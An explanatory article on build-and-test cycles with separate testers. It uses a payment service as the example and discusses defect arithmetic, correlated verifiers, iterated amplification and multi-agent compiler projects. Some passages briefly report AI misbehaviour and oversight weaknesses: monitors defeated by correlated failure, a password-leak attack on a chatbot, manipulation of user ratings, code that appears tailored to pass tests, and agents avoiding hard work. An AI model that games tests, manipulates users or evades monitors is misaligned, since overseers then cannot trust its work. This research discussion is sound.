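# Build-and-test cycles with separate validation teams for controlling defects in complex AI systems

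## What a build-and-test cycle with separate testers is

In a build-and-test cycle with separate testers, one person or AI process, the builder, writes part of a large system, and another, the tester, looks for defects in it. The tester reports what fails, the builder repairs it, and the tester tests it again. Several testers working on one product form a validation team. Designers split the system into parts and those parts into smaller ones, forming a tree called the decomposition. The same cycle runs at every level of the tree, from the smallest parts to the whole system.

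The use of separate testers is older than AI models that write code. In the early 1970s the US Army sponsored the first significant programme of independent verification and validation, for the Safeguard anti-ballistic missile system, and NASA set up its own in 1993. Such teams are separate from the development project and have their own budget, management and technical staff. Today AI models can both build and test, so adding testers is easy, but it is harder to say what a passed test proves.

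### A payment service that must not charge twice

Suppose a shop's computer sends a payment service a request to charge a customer $40, and the connection drops before a reply arrives. The shop cannot tell whether the charge went through. If it gives up, it may lose the sale, and if it resends the request, the customer may pay $80.

*The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field* (Jena and Dalal, 2025), a draft internet standard marked to expire in April 2026, describes a common way to keep retried payment requests from causing duplicate charges. (An idempotent operation has no further effect after the first time.) The shop attaches a unique random string, the idempotency key, to its request and sends the same key with every retry. When the key is new, the service processes the payment as usual. When the key belongs to a finished request, the service returns the earlier result and charges nothing.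 The service returns a 409 error if a retry arrives while the first request is still running, and a 422 error if the key is reused with different payment details.

A specification is the written statement of what a part or the whole system must do. For the whole service it can be one sentence: however often a request arrives with the same key, the service charges the card at most once. The designers divide the service into two parts. Storage keeps a record of each key and the result that belongs to it. The payment logic consults that record and decides whether to contact the card network. One full cycle for storage might go like this:

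1. **Specify.** Storage offers an operation named "claim". Given a key, it returns "new" if it holds no record of that key, and otherwise returns the record. If several claims for one key arrive together, exactly one of them gets "new". Storage may delete a record after 24 hours, to save space.
2. **Build.** The builder writes the operation in two steps: look for the key, then add it if it is missing.
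3. **Test.** The tester, working from the specification, sends claims one after another, and they all pass. Then the tester sends two claims for one key at the same moment. Both return "new", because both searches finish before either claim has added the key.
4. **Report.** The tester sends the builder a counterexample, a reproducible input on which the product breaks its specification. Here it consists of the two claims, the order in which their steps ran, the result the specification demands and the result that came back.
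5. **Repair.** The builder makes the search and the addition a single step that nothing can interrupt.
6. **Retest.** The tester runs the failing case again, and then all the earlier ones, since a repair can break something that used to work.

The flaw in step 2 is a defect, which is a flaw that makes the product behave wrongly under some condition. Storage worked correctly as long as claims came one at a time, so a tester who never thought of simultaneous claims would have passed it.

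If the payment logic had already been running on top of storage, the same defect would have appeared as an occasional double charge on a busy day, with many possible causes to rule out. *Agentic coding and agentic software testing go together*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes similar trouble in teams that use AI coding agents heavily, where the agents introduced subtle infrastructure bugs that took people weeks to find. The article recommends automatic tests especially for components that other software will depend on. This is one practitioner's experience and was not measured, but it is consistent with starting at the bottom of the tree.

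The tester also needs an oracle, which is whatever decides whether an observed output is correct. For the simultaneous claims, the tester could simply check that exactly one reply was "new". The correct output is less obvious when a request is retried after a server error. Stripe's *Idempotent requests*, the documentation of a large payment service, specifies that the retry receives the same error, because the service saves the first result whether it was a success or a failure. A tester who expected a fresh attempt would report a defect in a service that was working as designed. The correct output can also differ between services. If a shop resends a declined payment with the same key and a corrected card number, the draft standard prescribes a 422 for the changed details, while Payabli's *Prevent Duplicate Requests*, from another payment company, lists a 409. Both are valid, so the tester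 has to take the expected answer from the specification of the service being tested. If that specification doesn't cover a case, there is no oracle until somebody decides what the answer should be.

### The same cycle one level up

The payment logic goes through its own cycle, with a simple stand-in for storage. Once both parts pass, a new cycle starts for the whole service. At this level, the builder mostly connects the parts, and the tester sends requests from outside, as a shop would.

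One of these tests sends a payment, moves the clock forward 25 hours and sends the same payment again with the same key. The customer pays twice because storage has deleted the first payment's record, which was more than 24 hours old, and the payment logic treats a key without a record as a new request. Each part follows its specification, so testing either one against its own specification could not have caught the defect.

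Real services behave this way. Stripe may remove keys once they are at least 24 hours old, and it treats a request that reuses a removed key as new. Payabli keeps its keys for one minute. The draft standard lets each service choose the period and requires only that the service publish its expiry policy. The limit is therefore a documented feature for these companies, but it is a defect under a specification that promises at most one charge "however often" a request arrives.

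The repair changes a part's specification as well as its code. Suppose the designers decide that every key must include its creation time and that the payment logic must refuse any key more than 24 hours old. The payment logic goes through its own cycle again with the new rule, then the whole service goes through its cycle again, and the 25-hour test passes.

A defect still remains. If a shop's clock runs an hour fast, it stamps its keys an hour ahead of the real time. The payment logic then accepts them for 25 hours after the first request, but storage may delete the record after 24, so a retry in the last hour can charge the customer again. If all the test machines share one clock, no test will reveal this. A defect that every test so far has missed is called an escaped defect, and anyone who relies on the service would most like to know how many of these there are.

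### Verification, validation and the V-model

Everything described so far compares the product with a written specification, which may itself be wrong. In *Verifying and Validating Software Requirements and Design Specifications*, Boehm (1984) separated these two concerns into verification ("am I building the product right?") and validation ("am I building the right product?"), as quoted in GlobalSpec's *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems*.

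The payment service can pass every verification test and still fail validation. If an impatient customer clicks "pay" twice and the shop's web page generates a new key for each click, the service receives two different keys and charges the customer twice, as its specification requires. Someone has to watch customers or talk to shops to find this problem, because more tests against the specification's requirement about keys will not reveal it.

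Common usage mixes up "verification" and "validation". The IEEE software standard (2004) covers both under one heading, which includes checking that products conform to their requirements and that the software satisfies its intended use. The Capability Maturity Model, a scheme for assessing how organisations develop software, defines validation as a check that software "satisfies specified requirements", which is closer to what Boehm meant by verification. Validation teams also spend much of their time on verification, despite their name.

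Engineers often draw this arrangement as a letter V, called the V-model. The design stages run down the left arm, from the requirements of the whole system to the specification of its smallest parts. The testing stages run up the right arm, from the smallest parts back to the whole system. Each testing stage is paired with the design stage opposite it, and the document written in that design stage supplies the oracle for the test. In the payment service, the test with simultaneous claims is paired with the storage specification, and the 25-hour test is paired with the sentence about charging at most once. The V first appeared around 1982 at Hughes Aircraft, where engineers preparing a bid for an American air traffic control system wanted a testing strategy that would expose hidden defects. German and American engineers developed the concept separately in the late 1980s, the Germans for their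 defence ministry and the Americans for satellite systems.

The V-model drawing is slightly misleading because it puts the checking at the end, although someone could have found the double-click problem as soon as the requirement was written down. In the American version, time also runs only from left to right, whereas the team had to go back and rewrite a specification because of the double charge at 25 hours. The build-and-test cycle keeps the V-model's pairing of design and test, but teams expect to go through it more than once.

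### Why AI alignment took up the same structure

AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people want of them, came to use the same tree to solve a different problem. Training a model requires some way to judge its output, such as a program that determines who won a game of Go or a person who checks whether a photograph has the right label. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) addresses tasks that neither a program nor a single person can judge. One example is managing the security of a large computer network, where no one person can take in enough of the system to tell good decisions from bad ones. Training on a more convenient measure is risky, because a model rewarded for user satisfaction may learn to manipulate users into giving high ratings. The paper instead proposes dividing the task into pieces small enough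 for a person to judge. This approach relies on what alignment researchers call the factored cognition hypothesis, that people can break any task down until a human can do the smallest pieces.

Amplification means combining many copies of a weak agent into a more capable or more reliable one. *Capability amplification* (Christiano, 2016) gives the example of a person who wants to know whether table salt or sugar dissolves better in water, and whose question-answering system replies "I don't know". The person then asks it simpler questions about how to quantify solubility and how much of each substance dissolves in a litre of water. It answers 360 grams for salt and 2 kilograms for sugar, so the person concludes that sugar is about six times more soluble. In Christiano's notation, the weak system is A, and the combination of the person with as many uses of A as they need is A⁺. A⁺ can then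 take the place of A in a second round.

Repeating this without end leads to HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH". In HCH, a person can put questions to copies of themselves, who can consult further copies, and so on. Christiano proposed this thought experiment as a precise way to define a person's enlightened judgment. It works only if the people in it behave sensibly. If each person passes every question on unchanged, the chain never ends and nobody does any work. If each person instead answers what they can and splits the rest into easier questions, the chain ends and the answers pass back up.

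Christiano and colleagues turned the idea into a training method called iterated amplification. A person answers questions with the help of several copies of the current model, the model learns to predict this team's answers, and the next round uses copies of the improved model. They tried it on five toy problems, including finding the distance between two points in a network of 64. The model learned almost as quickly as one trained on the correct answers, but used about twice the computation per question. A hand-written program took the person's place in these experiments, and Christiano and colleagues say the results don't show whether people can break down interesting real tasks.

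There are serious doubts about that. Christiano asks how copies of a person who has never encountered calculus, each working for a single day, could write a good textbook on general relativity. No single copy might ever understand the subject, so the understanding would have to be spread across many of them. In MIRI's *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal*, Eliezer Yudkowsky goes further and says he sees no "consistent simultaneous setting of the variables where this whole scheme works". Christiano says he aims to build weak agents that are safe, combine them into a stronger one, and repeat. The payment service gives some reason for caution about the combining step, since its two parts each worked as they should but together charged twice. Testers can also go back to the payment service's storage and payment logic after release, whereas iterated amplification uses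 the tree only to produce training data and then discards it, so the finished model has no such parts to retest.

Even when the decomposition is sound, a deep tree of fallible agents needs a way to catch errors before they travel upward. If one copy had answered that 3,600 grams of salt dissolve in a litre, the person at the top would have declared salt the more soluble, and the final answer would not have looked odd. If each person consults ten copies and independently makes an error 1% of the time, and any error spoils the final answer, then a tree with one level of copies (11 people) gives a wrong answer about 10% of the time. With two levels (111 people), the figure is 67%, and with three (1,111 people), a wrong answer is almost certain. Real trees fail less often, because some errors do not matter and a careful person will notice an absurd reply. Christiano proposed having several copies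 discuss and vote on each decision, which he called reliability amplification. The engineers' solution is to put a tester at every level.

Both depend on the second check missing different defects from the first. A tester that is a copy of the builder may well have the same blind spots. If both assume that claims arrive one at a time, they will pass the faulty storage however many times they repeat the cycle. The value of a passed test therefore depends on how many defects the cycle removes and what changes when the testers resemble the builders.

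## How many defects a tester at each level can remove

### Repeating the cycle on one part

Suppose, for illustration, that a part has 100 defects and a tester finds 60% of the remaining defects in each cycle. The builder repairs everything the tester reports, but one repair in ten adds a new defect. In the first cycle, the tester finds 60 defects and the repairs add 6, which leaves 46 for the next cycle.

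To write this for any numbers, let N be the number of defects at the start of a cycle, c the share of them that the tester finds, and r the average number of new defects that each repair adds. The tester finds cN defects, the builder removes them and adds rcN new ones, and the number left is

N − cN + rcN = N × (1 − c(1 − r)).

With c = 0.6 and r = 0.1, each cycle multiplies the number of defects by 0.46, so four cycles bring 100 defects down to about 4.5.

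Suppose this tester can never detect 10 of the 100 defects, perhaps because the tester and the builder both assume that claims on the payment service's storage arrive one at a time. The cycle can then remove defects only from the other 90.

| Cycles completed | Defects left if all are visible | Defects left if 10 are invisible |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 46 | 51 |
| 2 | 21 | 29 |
| 3 | 10 | 19 |
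| 4 | 4.5 | 14 |
| 8 | 0.2 | 10.2 |

In the right-hand column, going from four cycles to eight removes fewer than four more defects, and at least ten remain however many cycles are run. It would be hard to tell from the tester's reports that ten defects are not visible, because the number found falls toward zero either way. In the first four cycles, the tester finds about 60, 28, 13 and 6 defects if all are visible, and about 54, 25, 11 and 5 if ten are not.

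All this depends on r staying below 1. At r = 1, every repair introduces one defect for each one it removes, so the total stays the same. Above 1, the total grows with each cycle, and it grows faster with a better tester because more reports lead to more repairs. With r = 1.2, four cycles turn 100 defects into about 157 if the tester finds 60% each time, and into about 194 if the tester finds 90%.

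The formula assumes that c stays the same from one cycle to the next, although the tester will probably find the easy defects first. It also assumes that the builder fixes every reported defect, that the tester never reports a defect that isn't there, and that all defects added by repairs are visible. If a tenth of the added defects were invisible, the floor in the example would be about 11 instead of 10.

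### Testing at several levels

The same calculation works for the tree. Suppose the smallest parts of a system contain 1,000 defects, and the testers at each of three levels catch 80% of the defects that reach them. That is roughly two cycles per level, since two cycles with the numbers above would remove 79%. Joining the parts creates 50 new interface defects at the second level, such as the payment service's double charge after 25 hours, and assembling the whole system creates 20 more at the third.

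Testers at each level remove 80% of the defects present. This leaves 200 defects after the first level, reduces 250 to 50 at the second, and reduces 70 to 14 at the third. If testing had not begun until the whole system was ready, removing 80% would have left 214.

Of the 14 defects that survive testing, about 8 began in the parts, 2 at the second level and 4 at the third. The 20 defects that first appear in the whole system account for more than a quarter of those that escape, because only one set of testers can catch them.

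These numbers are also illustrative, and the result depends mostly on the assumption that each level catches 80% of the defects that the levels below missed. If there are 50 defects among the original 1,000 that testers at all three levels are unable to detect, about 64 defects remain instead of 14. The calculation also assumes that interface defects are no harder to find than others, and it counts repairs that go wrong as part of the 20% that gets through.

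There is some reason to expect testing at several levels to remove more defects than the same number of cycles on one part. A tester at a higher level works from a different specification and exercises the system in different ways, so they may find a defect that nobody could see at lower levels. But a flaw deep inside a part can be harder to trigger by testing the whole system than by testing the part directly.

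### When miss rates multiply

In the simplest case, with one builder and one tester, if the builder gets 20% of parts wrong and the tester passes 10% of wrong parts, then 2% of all parts are wrong and still pass. Multiplying the two rates this way assumes that the failures are independent. The correct rate to use for the tester is the miss rate on this builder's mistakes. If the tester misses 10% of other people's mistakes but 60% of this builder's, 12% of all parts are wrong and still pass.

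*Godzilla Strategies* (2022), an online post, compares using one AI to oversee another with asking Godzilla to protect Tokyo from Mega-Godzilla. It started a long argument about whether extra safeguards help. One commenter called it a simple mathematical fact that adding safeguards lowers the chance that all of them fail, unless their failures are perfectly correlated. The post's author answered that the failures of many AI monitors would be "extremely highly correlated", since a single shift in how the monitored system thinks could defeat all of them. The author added that an extra safeguard only helps if it can't itself raise the chance of failure. The commenter's design partly meets that condition, because its monitor can only shut the other system down.

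Both have a point. Anything short of perfect correlation leaves some gain, but whether the extra tester was worth having depends on the size of that gain. A tester in a build-and-test cycle can also do somewhat more harm than the commenter's monitor, because the tester's reports lead to repairs.

Designers of AI systems still often assume that errors are independent. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), which describes a system where several model calls vote on each small step, makes this assumption because the calls use different random seeds and sampling temperatures. A new seed changes the path a model takes through a problem but not the model's knowledge or tendencies.

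*Odds Law* (2026) calculates how much reliability would improve if checkers made errors independently. A system accepts a candidate answer only if several checkers all approve it. Each approval multiplies the odds that the answer is right by a fixed number, the rate at which a checker accepts right answers divided by the rate at which it accepts wrong ones. Failures therefore decrease exponentially as checkers are added.

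*Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026) drops the assumption that checks are independent and lets some errors be harder to catch than others. The first few checks remove the easy errors, so later checks face harder ones. In a synthetic example, half the answers are right before checking, a checker accepts 30% of wrong answers on average, and two verdicts on the same wrong answer have a correlation of 0.3. If the checks were independent, 99.8% of the answers accepted after five checks would be right, but with the correlation only 95.3% are. Wrong answers pass all five checks 20 times as often as they would if the checks were independent, and they pass ten checks about 3,000 times as often.

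Han's model also includes errors that no checker catches, like the ten invisible defects. If half the answers are wrong and a tenth of the wrong ones pass every check, one in eleven accepted answers is wrong, no matter how many checks are run. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) proves a related result for majority votes among independent repeats of the same check. More repeats make the verdict steadier, but they don't change which answers the checker can tell apart.

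### What testers catch in practice

*Software Defect Origins and Removal Methods* (Jones, 2012) gives figures for human teams from Jones's work as a consultant. Most forms of testing find about 35% of defects or fewer, and about 7% of repairs contain new bugs. With c = 0.35 and r = 0.07, the formula gives 86% of defects removed after five rounds of testing and 96% after eight. Jones recommends at least eight forms of testing, yet he reports that all tests together seldom remove more than 85%. He doesn't state how many forms a typical project uses, so the comparison is loose, but it is consistent with later tests finding less than 35% of the defects that remain.

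*What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (Dong, 2026) measured the same thing much more directly for an AI tester. An AI auditor read 110 faulty Python functions eight times each. A model from a different vendor had written the functions, all of which had passed the tests shown to the builder but failed hidden ones. One reading caught 10.7% of the defects. Eight readings caught 30.0%, but would have caught about 60% if each had found 10.7% of the defects that remained. The eighth reading found less than 3% of the remaining defects, so c had dropped to about a quarter of its starting value. No functions were repaired between readings, so repairs did not affect the measurement.

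Eight readings also flagged 16.0% of correct functions at least once, because false alarms accumulate over repeated readings in the same way as catches.

The share of defects caught on a first look, c, varies greatly with the kind of defect. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026), AI reviewers accepted only about 1% of programs with planted bugs, which would make c about 0.99. Dong's functions contained a model's own mistakes, and tests had already filtered out the easy ones. Those functions are a closer match for estimating escaped defects, so a c measured on planted bugs could be badly misleading.

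The reviewers tested on planted bugs wrongly rejected 14% to 16% of correct programs, depending on the prompt. If 10 programs in 100 are faulty, a reviewer with the 16% rate would reject all or nearly all of those 10 and about 14 of the 90 correct ones. Most of the programs sent for repair would already work.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, show how spoiling right answers limits accuracy over many rounds. They asked models the same question repeatedly, each time with the previous answer in view. Their formula has nearly the same form as the one for the cycle, except that new errors come from right answers that the model changes. Accuracy moves towards f/(f + s), where f is the chance of fixing a wrong answer in each round and s is the chance of spoiling a right one. If a model fixes 30% of wrong answers and spoils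 5% of right ones in each round, its accuracy approaches about 86%, whatever it was at the start.

Curves calculated from a single round of self-correction closely matched measurements over five rounds for eight models on eight sets of questions. The models, which include GPT-4 Turbo, are now old, and they corrected themselves without a separate tester. Accuracy climbed towards 100% when a perfect checker stopped the models from changing right answers, and this result carries over well to build-and-test cycles. Rerunning every earlier test after a repair is an attempt to get some of that protection.

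### Reliability amplification

Christiano's 2016 proposal for reliability amplification is meant to offset the errors that build up in a tree of agents. According to CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, he gives the example of ten decisions that each fail 1% of the time combining into one that fails 9.6% of the time.

Christiano treats each agent as a random draw that is good with probability 1 − ε and bad with a small probability ε. A bad agent may work against the others. He draws three agents, lets them talk, and has each propose an action. Each agent then votes for every proposal it finds acceptable, and the system picks at random among the proposals with the most votes.

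If all three agents are good, the result is good. If two are bad, they outvote the good one, but for small ε the probability of this is only about 3ε². The probability of one bad agent and two good ones is about 3ε. In that case, picking a proposal at random would choose the bad one a third of the time, so the failure rate would still be about ε. The whole gain therefore comes from the good agents recognising good proposals better than chance. If they always do, a failure rate of 1% per decision falls to about 0.03%, and the combination of ten decisions fails about 0.3% of the time instead of 9.6%.

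Ordinary computers use the same method, running a calculation three times and taking the majority answer. Christiano gives three reasons why this method is harder to use with agents.

The good agents have to agree on one answer. Suppose there are 99 good answers and one bad one, and each agent picks one of the hundred at random. If agents with different good answers can't settle on one, nothing distinguishes the bad answer from the rest, and the failure rate stays at 1%. Long tasks make this worse, because a first step often makes sense only as part of one agent's plan. If that agent later fails, the others can't continue unless they share the plan.

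The agents also need roughly equal abilities. A bad agent that is much cleverer than the other two can steer them towards the weaker of their own proposals, or towards a flaw too subtle for them to notice.

Agents that spend time criticising one another's proposals have less time to work on their own, so the group may be more reliable but less capable.

That last cost leads to a condition for the whole scheme. Say that a round of capability amplification raises capability by Δ′ and makes failures R′ times as common, while a round of reliability amplification lowers capability by Δ and makes failures R times rarer. Some mixture of the two improves both if

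Δ′ / log R′ > Δ / log R.

The logarithms are there because failure rates multiply from round to round, while capability adds up. The left side is the capability gained for each unit of reliability lost, and the right side is the capability lost to regain that unit.

For example, suppose a capability round adds 3 points and multiplies the failure rate by 10, while a reliability round subtracts 2 points and divides the failure rate by 100. Two capability rounds and one reliability round then add 4 points and leave the failure rate unchanged. If a reliability round only halved the failure rate, offsetting one capability round would take more than three reliability rounds, losing over 6 points to the capability round's gain of 3. Christiano called his condition "quite plausible but definitely not a sure thing".

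He was counting failures that occur at random. When most copies get a question wrong, voting makes the wrong answer more likely. He set this problem aside and called it security amplification.

### Checkers and votes in experiments

*A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs* (Watts and Sokol, 2026) tests a scheme similar to a builder with a validation team. One model generates an answer, and n identical checkers judge it separately. If at least k approve, the system outputs the answer. Otherwise, the generator starts again from scratch.

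In one task, GPT-4o-mini solved a maths problem, and then a user insisted on a wrong answer. The model gave a wrong answer in 62 of 100 trials. Checkers using the same model approved 73% of right answers and 21% of wrong ones. With six checkers, 15.6% of the 1,000 answers that got through were wrong, at 6.6 times the cost of an unchecked answer. In the other task, a GPT-3.5 customer service bot had to keep a password from an attacker. It leaked the password in 11 of 50 trials without checkers and in 3.2% of approved replies with them.

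Watts and Sokol say k was 4 in both experiments, but their formula gives the predictions they report only when k = 3. With k = 4, it gives failure rates of about 4% and 0.4%, well below what they measured. Anyone reusing their numbers should probably assume that three approvals were enough.

They predicted the failure rates in two ways. The first method assumed every bad answer had the same chance of approval, and the second used a separate chance for each sampled answer. For the password task, the methods predicted 2.2% and 4.2%, and the measured rate was 3.2%. The gap between the methods grows quickly as the target failure rate falls. Reaching one failure in a trillion would cost 41 times as much as an unchecked reply by the first method's estimate and 160 times as much by the second's. Both figures are extrapolated very far from a single attack prompt and 50 sampled replies.

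The scheme can in theory reach an arbitrarily low failure rate if the answer that checkers approve most often is a good one. If checkers approve some bad answer more often than any good one, adding checkers and raising the threshold selects for that bad answer. Nobody can rule this out when there are too many possible answers to list.

Unlike voting on answers, checking can work when the generator is wrong most of the time, as it was on the maths problem. A majority vote needs each voter to be right more than half the time. *DIANOIA* (2026) reports that voting among five samples lowered accuracy from 70.0% to 56.7% on a set of hard competition maths problems, many of which the model usually got wrong. On short programming tasks, voting gained only 2 points, because correct programs can be written in many ways, which splits the votes. This is Christiano's problem of agreeing on one answer.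 Testers' verdicts are much easier to count because each is either pass or fail.

Voting works extremely well on the right task. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called MAKER that used voting to solve the Towers of Hanoi with 20 disks, making all 1,048,575 required moves correctly. The goal of the puzzle is to move a stack of disks between three pegs without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. For each move, MAKER makes separate calls to gpt-4.1-mini, a small model, until one answer is three votes ahead of every other. It discards replies that are too long or badly formatted, which tend to come from a model whose reasoning has gone wrong.

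If a call is right with probability p and all the wrong calls agree with one another, the right answer gets k votes ahead first with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ).

If one call in 1,000 is wrong, requiring a lead of two votes gives a 35% chance of finishing the puzzle without a mistake, and requiring a lead of three gives a 99.9% chance. The lead needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves, so very long tasks need few extra calls per move.

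The puzzle suited this method unusually well. Every prompt contained the full strategy, so no call required planning. Each position had exactly one right move, so the system could count votes by exact match. The moves were much alike, and their error rates hardly changed as disks were added. Errors also looked nearly independent, since in two runs over 10,000 sampled moves, no move went wrong both times. Someone building a payment service has none of these advantages, because the plan is part of the work, many different programs would be correct, and some parts are far harder than others. In a preliminary test, Meyerson and colleagues had a version of the system divide up multiplication problems for itself. It solved all the five-digit problems and about 95% of the six-digit ones.

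Even in the puzzle, one move needed 18 votes. In sample replies that got it wrong, the model had read the list of disks on a peg from the wrong end and mistaken the bottom disk for the top one. The correct move still won the vote. If the misreading had been more common than the correct reading, requiring a larger lead would only have made the wrong move more likely to win, and the run would have failed even with the other million moves correct.

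## Dividing the system into parts that can be built and tested

A tester can work on one part before the rest exists only if the part has an interface, a specification and a test that runs without the neighbouring parts. The interface lists the operations that other parts may call and each operation's inputs and outputs. To run the test, the designers usually need simple stand-ins for the neighbouring parts.

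The payment service's storage meets all of these conditions. Its interface is a single operation, "claim", and its specification requires that exactly one of several simultaneous claims gets "new". The tester could check this before anyone had written the payment logic, and so found that the builder's code searched for a key and added it in two separate steps.

The designers could have drawn the boundary slightly differently and given storage a "find" operation, which returns the record for a key if there is one, and an "add" operation, which saves a record. The payment logic's specification would then require it to call "find" and, if there was no record, to call "add" and charge the card. If a retry arrived just after the original request, the payment logic might call "find" for both requests before calling "add" for either, and the customer would pay twice.

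The flaw is the same as before, but now neither part-level tester will report it. "Find" and "add" meet their specification, and the payment logic meets its own. Neither specification includes the rule that only one of two simultaneous requests may go ahead, so neither tester has an oracle for it. This is an interface defect, in which parts that each meet their own specification fail when combined.

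The tester of the whole service could still catch it, but only if two requests happen to arrive at almost the same instant, whereas a storage tester can pause one claim halfway on purpose. The original division is better because it keeps the whole promise inside one part. Designers can't always do that. For example, the age limit on keys concerns both storage and the payment logic, so they have to write it into both specifications and test it one level up.

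### Sixteen agents write a C compiler

*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Carlini, February 2026) describes how 16 AI agents wrote a C compiler from scratch. A compiler translates programmers' code into instructions for a processor. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.6, then the newest model from Anthropic, where Carlini is a researcher. In two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, they produced about 100,000 lines of code for just under $20,000. The resulting compiler could build a bootable Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, for three families of processor. It also compiled large programs such as the database Postgres and passed 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites.

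Each agent worked in an isolated environment on its own copy of the code. To claim a task, it wrote a small text file named after the task into a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same task, the version-control program Git forced the second to choose another. On finishing, the agent merged the others' changes with its own, uploaded the result and deleted the task file. A new session then started with no memory of earlier ones and relied on the notes they had left. No agent was in charge, and each usually took what Carlini calls the "next most obvious" problem.

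Most of the division into parts came from the tests. A compiler test suite consists of many small programs that can each fail separately, so sixteen agents could work on sixteen different failures. Carlini put most of the effort into tests and feedback, because an agent with a faulty test will solve the wrong problem. A fast option ran a random 1% or 10% of the tests. Each agent got the same sample every time, so it could tell when it had broken something, but different agents got different samples, which spread the checking over the whole suite. After the pass rate reached 99%, each agent worked on getting a different open-source program to compile.

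The special roles that Carlini lists for agents include removing duplicate code, improving speed, criticising the design and writing documentation, but not testing. Existing test suites checked the agents' work, as did further tests that Carlini designed after observing their mistakes.

Shape of Code's *Investigating an LLM generated C compiler* (2026) offers a rough calculation of what separate testing is worth. The compiler has 351 files. If a model gets each file right with probability 0.9, independently of the others, it will get all 351 right in about one attempt in 10¹⁶. Now divide the compiler into 32 phases of 11 files and test each phase separately. A phase comes out right with probability 0.9¹¹, or about 31%, so it takes about three attempts on average, and the whole compiler takes about 100 phase builds. (The post prints 3.1%, but its other figures follow from 31%.)

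All of that saving depends on being able to test whether each phase is correct. The calculation also assumes that 32 correct phases make a correct compiler, which ignores interface defects.

### Stuck on the Linux kernel

The method stopped working when the agents started on the Linux kernel. The kernel consists of many files, but compiling it was a single task with a single result. Every agent ran into the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote the other agents' fixes, so running sixteen agents was no better than running one.

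The agents had no way to test a few files at a time. Carlini gave them one by using GCC, an established C compiler whose output engineers already trusted, as an oracle. A new test program compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC and the rest with Claude's compiler. If the mixed kernel worked, the fault was not in the files that Claude's compiler had handled. If it failed, the program recompiled some of those files with GCC and tested again to narrow the search. Agents testing different random sets of files found different bugs, so they could work in parallel again, and eventually Claude's compiler could handle every file.

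Some pairs of files still failed when Claude's compiler translated both, although each file worked when GCC translated the other. Carlini does not say what was wrong with them, but a mismatch like the following could cause such a failure. Suppose code in file A passes a 32-bit number to code in file B through a 64-bit slot in the processor. Claude's compiler translates A into code that leaves garbage in the unused half of the slot, and translates B into code that relies on that half being zero. If GCC's code always sets the unused half to zero and never relies on it, file A works with GCC's version of B, and B works with GCC's version of A, but the two can fail when Claude's compiler translates both.

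In those mixed kernels, GCC's files were stand-ins for the rest of the system, and they tolerated more errors than the files they replaced. The payment service has the same problem if its stand-in for storage never deletes a record. The payment logic will then pass a test that it would fail with the real storage after 25 hours. A stand-in should copy the awkward behaviour of the component it replaces as well as its normal responses.

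Random sampling is also a slow way to find pairs. If Claude's compiler gets a tenth of the files, a particular bad file will be among them in one build out of ten, but both files in a bad pair will be in only about one build out of a hundred. Carlini found the pairs with delta debugging, a technique that starts from a large failing set and keeps removing items as long as the failure persists.

### Defects that the compiler's own tests missed

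Towards the end of the project, new features often broke things that already worked. Carlini added automatic checks to prevent this and tried hard to remove several known limitations, but did not fully succeed, and both new features and repairs kept causing damage. This would be expected if r, the number of new defects per repair in the formula for repeated cycles, had risen towards 1, but nobody measured it.

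The code that starts Linux on x86 processors must fit into 32 kilobytes. Claude's compiler produced more than 60 kilobytes, so GCC compiles that code instead. The programs Claude's compiler produces are also less efficient than GCC's, even when GCC's optimisations are switched off.

Lattner (2026), who built the widely used compiler Clang, reviewed the code in *The Claude C Compiler* and called it a competent textbook implementation, of the kind a strong undergraduate team might produce early in a project. The design follows the layers that compiler engineers settled on decades ago, so the agents did not have to work out how to divide the compiler. But several choices looked like attempts to pass tests, and Lattner expected the compiler to do poorly on programs unlike those in its test suite.

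Shape of Code found that one part of the compiler had no effect on the output in a few trials. This part should notice when a program repeats a calculation and arrange to do it only once. Tests of the whole compiler won't reveal the problem because the compiled program still gives the right answer, so someone has to test the part against its own specification. The compiler also accepted many invalid programs, such as ones that declare the same variable twice.

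Random testing gave a more direct measure. Regehr (2026), whose research group makes two tools that generate random C programs, cites a trial that used both. Despite its 99% pass rate, the compiler silently produced wrong output for 14 of 101 programs from one tool and 5 of 101 from the other.

Regehr then shrank each new failure to a few lines and had Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, repair the cause. After 11 repairs, about 200,000 random programs from each tool produced no further failures. This partly answers Lattner's worry, because it shows that the agents had not tied the design so closely to its tests that it could not handle other programs, at least within the part of C that these tools generate. Regehr expects more defects outside that part.

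At least three of the 11 bugs look like interface defects. This compiler often keeps C's 32-bit integers in 64-bit storage. Two of the bugs arose because one piece of code reported the type of the storage, while the code that called it needed the type of the number. The difference matters when a program widens a number, because the 32 bits that represent −5 must become the 64-bit number −5 if the type is signed, but 4,294,967,291 if it is unsigned. In the third bug, an optimisation relied on a value's type label without checking that the label was correct.

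A more exact interface might have prevented the first two. "Return the type of this expression" can reasonably be read in two ways, and a tester who reads it the same way as the builder will pass the builder's work whichever reading they share. The specification should state which type is meant and give an example where the two differ.

### Planners, workers and a judge

Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, has tried much larger teams. *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (Lin, January 2026) describes its first design, in which agents of equal rank used a lock to claim tasks. Twenty agents got about as much done as two or three. They held the lock too long, failed to release it, or changed the shared task list without first taking the lock.

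Carlini's agents had used locks without this trouble. One likely reason is that each locked a single task with its own file, so a forgotten lock would have blocked only that task. Cursor's agents all had to lock and update the same file.

Cursor replaced the locks with a simpler check for conflicting updates, but the agents then avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes because none of them was responsible for any large piece.

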